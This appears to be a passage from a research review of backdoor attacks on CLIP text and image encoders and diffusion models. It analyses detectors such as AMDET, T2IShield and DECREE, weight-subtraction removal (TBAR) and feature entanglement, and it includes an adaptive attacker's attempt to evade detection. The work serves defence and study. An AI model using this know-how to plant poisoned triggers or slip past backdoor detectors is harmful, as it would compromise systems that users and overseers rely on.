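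*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* reports that triggered and target images overlap in image-only contrastive encoders, which helps explain the failure on SimCLR. Training loss in these encoders also falls at a similar pace on poisoned and clean data, whereas in supervised models it falls much faster on poisoned data. The contrastive attacks in that paper put the trigger on images of the target class. When Huang and colleagues did the same in CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, DAO flagged 11.45% of clean images at the threshold that caught 95% of poisoned ones, compared with 0.28% for the usual patch attack. Shared content therefore brings triggered and ordinary images closer together in CLIP too, though far from completely. Whether triggered images are separate from the rest varies with the loss, the encoder and the choice of images to poison.

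### Measuring trigger-free neighbours with the same tools

The only result here about clean images is that their k-distances hardly changed as poisoned samples became more common in a batch. The k-distance distribution and the detection scores pool clean images of every kind, as average accuracy does, so a change limited to images of bananas and lemons could be missed. Huang and colleagues also compute every score within a single encoder and do not compare an image's neighborhood in a poisoned model with its neighborhood in a clean one.

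Their scores would suit such a comparison well because they depend only on distances, so researchers could compare two separately trained encoders without the Procrustes alignment that complicates the lorikeet test. They could check whether each ordinary photograph of a lemon has the same nearest neighbours and k-distance in both encoders. They would also need to measure distances to fixed groups of images, such as real bananas and vans, because a whole neighbourhood can shift without any change in its internal distances.

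Huang and colleagues have already done much of the training. For each of nine attacks, they trained one ResNet-50 model on the poisoned data and another on the filtered data. Seven of the filtered models have attack success rates below 1%, so differences among them would give an estimate of how much the embeddings of lemons and vans vary between nearly clean training runs. If the lemon embeddings in the poisoned models differed from those in the filtered models by clearly more than that, and the van embeddings did not, CLIP would show the first part of Chen and Zhu's signature.

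## Evidence from the tokens and weights of backdoored CLIP models

Some researchers study the calculation that produces an input's embedding, examining the vectors of individual tokens in a prompt or the changes that an attack makes to the weights. They report regular patterns in backdoored CLIP models, though some of these also occur in models that nobody attacked.

### How a trigger makes tokens alike

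CLIP's text encoder produces one vector for each token of a prompt, including a start marker and an end marker. To compare a text with an image, CLIP uses only the vector at the end marker, whereas Stable Diffusion's denoiser reads the whole sequence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, measured how a trigger affects this sequence. For token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, they average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

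$$\mathrm{Sim}_X = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i, x_j).$$

The sum includes each token paired with itself. For three tokens, a similarity of 0.1 between different tokens gives a score of (3 + 6 × 0.1)/9 = 0.4, and a similarity of 0.7 gives 0.8.

The researchers scored 375 ordinary and 375 triggered prompts on backdoored versions of CLIP, SigLIP and LongCLIP, a variant for longer texts. Triggered prompts typically scored around 0.8, clearly above ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues call this feature assimilation. If the vectors are scaled to unit length, a score of 0.8 means that at least 80% of their total squared length lies along one direction. This is a kind of low rank, but it is a property of the tokens of one triggered prompt in one encoder, not of drift.

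Wang and colleagues trace assimilation to attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from others. Tokens attend mostly to the start marker in ordinary prompts, but mostly to the trigger in a prompt such as "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" is the trigger. As the attack trained the encoder, attention shifted to the trigger almost in step with the rise in similarity.

A short calculation shows how the two are connected. Suppose that every token gives a share $1-\epsilon$ of its attention to the same token, which contributes the vector $u$, and the rest to other tokens, which contribute $w_i$ on average. The attention output for token $i$ is then

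$$o_i = (1-\epsilon)\,u + \epsilon\, w_i.$$

For $u = (1, 0)$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two tokens with $w_1 = (0, 1)$ and $w_2 = (0, -1)$, the outputs are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1). The outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although $w_1$ and $w_2$ point in opposite directions.

But ordinary prompts also concentrate attention on one token, the start marker, without becoming as uniform. The proof in *Assimilation Matters* accounts for this by assuming that the start marker contributes a short vector and the trigger a longer one. If $u$ is (0.1, 0), the two outputs become (0.09, 0.1) and (0.09, −0.1), with a similarity of −0.10. Wang and colleagues do not report measuring these lengths.

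The proof's last step is weaker. The proof assumes that each layer adds only a small attention output to a token's existing vector. Such a small change leaves two tokens about as similar as they were, so assimilation would have to build up over many layers, which the proof does not cover. CLIP's text encoder also lets tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so a trigger at the end of a prompt cannot influence the words before it through attention.

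### Finding backdoored text encoders

Wang and colleagues built AMDET, a detector that tests for assimilation without needing the trigger. Because text consists of discrete tokens, AMDET searches for a continuous vector $v$ and inserts it after the start marker of ordinary prompts. The search favours a $v$ that makes the tokens alike, moves the prompt's embedding away from its original position, and has a different effect in a trusted clean version of the encoder.

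AMDET was tested on 3,600 models. Half contained backdoors, with 20 models for each combination of encoder, attacker's target (text or image) and trigger length (one to 15 tokens). The other half had only harmless fine-tuning on image captions. Precision is the share of flagged models that really had a backdoor, recall is the share of backdoored models that AMDET flagged, and F1 combines the two.

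| Encoder | Target | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | text | 87.30% | 91.67% | 89.43% |
| CLIP | image | 87.74% | 90.67% | 89.18% |
| LongCLIP | text | 88.29% | 98.00% | 92.89% |
| LongCLIP | image | 87.88% | 94.65% | 91.14% |
| SigLIP | text | 100% | 79.67% | 88.68% |
| SigLIP | image | 100% | 78.66% | 88.06% |

AMDET's average F1 is 89.90%. If each row includes 300 clean models, AMDET wrongly flagged about 40 each for CLIP and LongCLIP, and none for SigLIP.

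These results cover three encoders and two kinds of target, but only one way of planting the backdoor. In both attacks, the attacker controls the loss and combines attraction with preservation, as in Rickrolling. The tests do not show whether assimilation occurs when a victim trains CLIP on poisoned pairs with the usual contrastive loss. They also do not cover image triggers, which most attacks on CLIP use.

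Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows about AMDET could evade detection by adding a penalty for similar tokens to the training loss. The backdoor still worked at least 97.5% of the time, and AMDET still detected at least 96% of the models. They do not report how similar the tokens of triggered prompts were in these models, so the test does not show whether a backdoor can work without assimilation.

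### Assimilation in diffusion models

The same group had earlier found a related pattern in the denoiser's cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image responds to each token (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *T2IShield*). In ordinary prompts the maps differ because each reflects its token's meaning, but in triggered prompts the other tokens' maps come to resemble the trigger's.

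One of their measures is the average distance between the individual maps $M^{(i)}$ and the mean map $\bar M$:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\bigl\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\bigr\rVert,$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. For an image with two regions and two tokens with maps (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), $F$ is about 0.57. If both maps are (0.5, 0.5), $F$ is zero.

T2IShield compared 3,000 ordinary prompts with 3,000 triggered ones under two attacks, Rickrolling and a version of VillanDiffusion that changes the U-Net but keeps the text encoder frozen. $F$ was lower for triggered prompts, especially under Rickrolling, but the values still overlapped considerably with those for ordinary prompts. A second detector uses the covariance between maps and learns from labelled examples of both attacks. T2IShield reached an F1 of 88.9%, close to AMDET's, although AMDET classifies models rather than prompts.

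Rickrolling makes the tokens' attention maps alike by making their vectors alike. Cross-attention computes each token's map from its vector, so tokens with identical vectors have identical maps. VillanDiffusion leaves the token vectors unchanged, so AMDET would find nothing in them, and the altered denoiser must be what makes the maps alike. Attacks on the text encoder and on the denoiser can therefore have a similar effect on cross-attention.

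This is the best evidence so far for a regularity across different components, but it has an exception. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) also observed assimilation under Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, but not under Textual Inversion, which they had used to make the prompt "beautiful car" produce an image of a chow chow dog.

The aim of the attack may explain the difference. In the first two attacks, the trigger overrides the rest of the prompt and produces a fixed scene or picture, so the other words have to lose their influence. AMDET's tests use triggers of this kind too. A Textual Inversion trigger can act more like an ordinary word with the wrong meaning, so the other words keep their influence. If this is right, assimilation should also be weak in Chen and Zhu's main experiments, which use the variant of Rickrolling that adds a style and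 keeps the rest of the prompt. Researchers could check this by computing $\mathrm{Sim}_X$ for triggered prompts in the black-and-white encoder.

Assimilation is now a common tool for studying diffusion backdoors. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark, uses it as a standard visualisation, and *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks how attention to the end marker changes as the image forms. These studies all compare triggered prompts with ordinary ones, and none measures whether a trigger-free prompt close to the target, such as "grayscale photo", has moved.

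Chew and colleagues examined the neighbourhood of the trigger, not the target. In a two-dimensional projection of the text embeddings, "beautiful car" moved from near variants such as "beautiful automobile" to next to "chow chow". Misspelling the trigger as "beautful car" produced a car again. The backdoor moved one phrase and apparently left close variants usable, which differs from damage that spreads around the target.

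### Backdoor-like features in clean encoders

AMDET's search also succeeded on OpenAI's original CLIP text encoder, which nobody had deliberately backdoored. When Wang and colleagues inserted the recovered vector into Stable Diffusion prompts, the system generated almost the same image regardless of the other words. They call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that mislead a model on nearly any input. The vector need not match any real token, so a user might be unable to type it.

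AMDET tells natural features from planted ones by examining the loss landscape, which is how the search's loss changes as $v$ moves slightly in two perpendicular directions. At each point on a grid, it computes the two principal curvatures and counts how many are positive. All of them are positive for a bowl such as $x^2+y^2$, but only half are for a saddle such as $x^2-y^2$. The landscape tended to be a smooth bowl for backdoored models and irregular for clean ones, so AMDET flags a model only if at least 80% of the curvatures are positive.

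Wang and colleagues argue that the bowl forms because the attacker's training optimised the trigger, making it a local minimum. However, the training adjusts the encoder's weights while the trigger stays fixed, and it uses a different loss from AMDET's. A search that ran to convergence could also reach a minimum in a clean model. The difference in shape is therefore an empirical finding that the theory does not guarantee.

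The separation is also incomplete. The table shows how the results of a test on CLIP change with the required share of positive curvatures. The last column assumes equal numbers of backdoored and clean models.

| Required share | Precision | Recall | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.43% | 100% | about 58% |
| 70% | 68.96% | 100% | about 45% |
| 80% | 75.65% | 97.33% | about 31% |
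| 90% | 78.41% | 90.11% | about 25% |

A stricter threshold rules out many natural features, but the detector still flags some clean models as backdoored, even at thresholds where it starts to miss real attacks.

AMDET also depends on its trusted copy of the encoder, and detected no backdoored models without comparing against it. Its recall fell from 97.33% to 48.57% when the search for assimilation was removed. Assimilation thus helps to find a backdoor, but, as with drift, establishing that an attacker put it there requires a clean reference.

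Image encoders present a similar problem. DECREE, the method introduced in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), searches for a small patch that gives many different images nearly the same embedding. Any encoder may have such a patch if the patch can be large enough, so DECREE judges an encoder by how small the patch is. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, ran it on CLIP models of two sizes. The table gives the patch's size as a share of the largest possible one:

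| Image encoder | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.74% | 30.08% |
| Noise patch (BadNets) | 2.12% | 1.94% |
| Noise over the whole image (Blended) | 4.45% | 3.55% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 9.23% | 4.39% |

The patches for backdoored models are reportedly an order of magnitude smaller than those for clean models. This holds for the noise patch on the larger model, where the ratio is about 15, but the ratio for WaNet on the smaller model is only 1.6. Patch sizes for the two clean encoders differ by a factor of two, so a sensible threshold depends on the architecture. DECREE also fails to detect BadCLIP.

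In another case, DECREE recovered a patch from a CLIP model whose backdoor used a wave pattern to trigger the label "banana". Both this model and the clean CLIP model labelled every image with the recovered patch "television", so the patch had exposed an existing bias. Only a comparison of the two models' scores revealed "banana", the class whose scores had shifted most. Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that a backdoor may sometimes amplify a bias the model already has.

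These cases, like the birthday cake trigger in models trained on unpoisoned data, show that a clean encoder can contain patterns that dominate its output. The collapse of many inputs onto one point therefore does not prove that the encoder was attacked.

### Subtracting a backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem and colleagues also asked whether the backdoor forms a separate part of the change in CLIP's weights. They built on task arithmetic, which treats a model's weights as one long vector. Subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights afterward gives a task vector. Adding this vector to a model can give it the corresponding skill, and subtracting the vector can remove the skill.

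To remove a backdoor, they fine-tune the backdoored model further on a small set of triggered images paired with the attacker's target. This strengthens the backdoor and indicates which way the weights move when it grows. They then go in the opposite direction:

$$\hat\tau_t = \theta_{b+t}-\theta_b, \qquad \hat\theta_c = \theta_b-\alpha\,\hat\tau_t.$$

Here $\theta_b$ are the weights of the backdoored model, $\theta_{b+t}$ the weights after the extra fine-tuning, $\hat\tau_t$ the estimated trigger vector and $\hat\theta_c$ the cleaned weights. The researchers choose $\alpha$ using a validation set. Suppose a model has two weights, which are (2, 5) after the original training and (3, 7) after the attacker's fine-tuning. If extra training on triggered images moves them to (3, 9), the trigger vector is (0, 2). Subtracting it once from (3, 7) gives (3, 5), which reverses the attacker's change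 to the second weight but keeps the change to the first.

The TBAR method was tested on full CLIP models fine-tuned on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The method used another 1,500 triggered pairs to estimate the trigger vector.

| Model and attack | Success rate before | Success rate after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, noise patch | 84.48% | 0.38% | 61.69% | 59.28% |
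| ViT-B/32, Blended | 99.67% | 0.09% | 61.39% | 60.46% |
| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 93.12% | 0.05% | 61.32% | 60.14% |
| ViT-L/14, noise patch | 99.93% | 0.14% | 74.89% | 74.16% |
| ViT-L/14, BadCLIP | 99.97% | 0.14% | 74.83% | 72.67% |

On the larger model, BadCLIP still had a success rate of 73.63% after CleanCLIP. However, TBAR used examples of the true trigger in these tests, and CleanCLIP did not. When the researchers replaced the true trigger with DECREE's reconstruction, success rates on the smaller model still fell below 1% for all three attacks in the table. On the larger model, the noise patch still had a success rate of 15.28%, and this approach could not be used against BadCLIP because DECREE cannot detect it.

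Successful removal doesn't prove that the backdoor and the ordinary skills are separate, since a method could remove a backdoor by damaging the model in general. Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore state a stronger condition. Let $\tau_c$ be the clean part of the weight change and $\tau_t$ the trigger part. With $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ as the weights before the attack, full separation requires

$$f(x;\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}+\tau_c+\tau_t) = \begin{cases} f(x;\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}+\tau_c) & \text{for clean images,}\\ f(x;\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}+\tau_t) & \text{for triggered images.}\end{cases}$$

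The trigger part should not affect clean images, and it should be enough to create the backdoor in the original model. To test this, the researchers trained CLIP's image encoder as a classifier on three datasets, with 3% of the images poisoned. They measured error as how often the two sides of the equation gave different labels, and found it was low over a wide range of scales for both parts. They computed the clean part by subtracting the trigger part from the full change, so the two must add up to the full change, but that does not guarantee that the labels agree.

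The trigger vector also worked on other models. A vector estimated on ImageNet, where the target was "orange", reduced the success rate of the same patch on a scene dataset, SUN397, from 91.20% to 0.99%, although the target there was "river". For the trigger with noise over the whole image, the rate fell from 99.85% to 5.08%, but clean accuracy also dropped by almost 12 points. The vector thus seems to capture mainly how the encoder responds to the trigger, and less which target the attacker chose. Chen and Zhu's account centres on the target, so the part of the weight change that the vector captures may not be the part that would displace the target's neighbours.

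Separability does not seem to depend on contrastive training. TBAR also worked on DINO, an image encoder trained on unlabelled images without a contrastive loss. Attack success rates fell from at least 99% to at most 0.11%, while clean accuracy dropped by about five points. If separable weights are a signature of backdoors, encoders trained in different ways share it. Separable weights are also typical of harmless skills, which is why task arithmetic works.

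### One direction in weight space and many in embedding space

A trigger vector is a single direction in weight space, but this does not make the resulting drift low-rank. Any weight change, however complicated, is one direction once all the weights are written as one long list. Take a layer with four weights in a 2 × 2 matrix and the change

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

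Written as a list, the change is (1, 0, 0, 1), a single vector that TBAR could subtract. It moves the output for the input (1, 0) by (1, 0) and the output for (0, 1) by (0, 1). These drifts are perpendicular, so together they have rank two, the highest possible for a two-dimensional output. In a layer with 768 inputs and outputs, one trigger vector could cause drift in 768 independent directions.

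Full separation would also be evidence against the other half of Chen and Zhu's signature. If the trigger part has no effect on clean images, it cannot displace ordinary photographs of bananas or lemons, so any drift near the target would have to come from the part the method classes as clean.

The published results do not rule out some displacement of the embeddings, because the test compares only predicted labels. The embedding of a lemon photograph can move a long way without changing its label. Clean accuracy in the classification tests also fell by about 4% on average after the subtraction, and Abdelraheem and colleagues do not report which classes lost most. Measuring embeddings before and after the subtraction would show whether fruit moves more than vehicles. The two models share a starting point, so their embeddings could be compared without a rotation. However, the comparison would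 show the effect of the estimated vector, which may differ from the effect of the original attack.

### Entangled features in contrastive encoders

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Li, Pang and colleagues describe the backdoor and the ordinary task as "deeply intertwined", because triggered images and clean images of the target class mix in the encoder's feature space.

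The two findings can both be true, because one concerns the positions of inputs and the other concerns weights. For example, an encoder could have one output and the weights (1, 1), where the first input coordinate records the visual features of a banana and the second records the trigger. A real banana, (1, 0), and a triggered image without a banana, (0, 1), both produce an output of 1, so they share a position and are completely entangled. But they reach that position through separate weights, so subtracting (0, 1) from the weights reduces the triggered image's output to 0 and leaves the banana's at 1.

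Li, Pang and colleagues also provide evidence on weights by fine-pruning the network, which deletes the neurons that respond least to clean images. In a supervised model, deleting about 240 neurons eliminated the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoder, the attack success rate and clean accuracy fell together, and the defence had to delete almost all the neurons. This suggests that the backdoor relies on neurons that the encoder also uses for clean images.

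Another pruning rule, which uses no images, worked better. It deletes channels whose weights make them unusually sensitive to changes in their input. With a well-chosen threshold, it left the contrastive encoder with an attack success rate of 14.3% and a clean accuracy of 80.4%. Workable thresholds ranged only from 2.2 to 3.0, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 in the supervised model. The backdoor is therefore partly separable by its weights even in an encoder with entangled features, though less easily than in a supervised one.

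The experiments also differ in ways that could affect how separable a backdoor is. Li, Pang and colleagues trained small image-only encoders on poisoned data from the start and put the trigger on images of the target class, so the encoders could have learned the trigger response and the target's features together. Abdelraheem and colleagues added the backdoor to encoders that already had well-developed features, which may make it easier to subtract. In their caption experiments, they put the trigger on randomly chosen images.

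Changing the trigger's size shows how much the image-only attack depends on the target's features. With MoCo, on images 32 pixels wide, the attack had a success rate of 64.3% with a patch 10 pixels wide, but only 0.8% with one 20 pixels wide. This drop fits the group's earlier similarity bound, which falls again when the trigger is too strong. In supervised models, larger triggers did not weaken the attack.

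To find out where in the network the backdoor develops, Li, Pang and colleagues cut a SimCLR encoder off at different depths and trained a classifier on what remained:

| Last part kept | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, block 1 | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Layer 3, block 2 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Layer 4, block 1 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Layer 4, block 2 | 83.1% | 86.4% |

In a ResNet encoder trained on images alone, the backdoor grows stronger with depth, as do the features for ordinary classification. This result may not carry over to CLIP's transformers. AMDET's attention measurements come from CLIP, but they are averaged over all layers and heads, so they cannot show where in the text encoder the backdoor is.

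TBAR could help distinguish between the possible explanations for entanglement. Researchers could apply it to two CLIP models trained from scratch, one with the trigger on unrelated images and one with the trigger on real bananas with truthful captions. If subtraction damaged banana recognition only in the second model, the choice of images to poison would matter more to entanglement than contrastive training itself.
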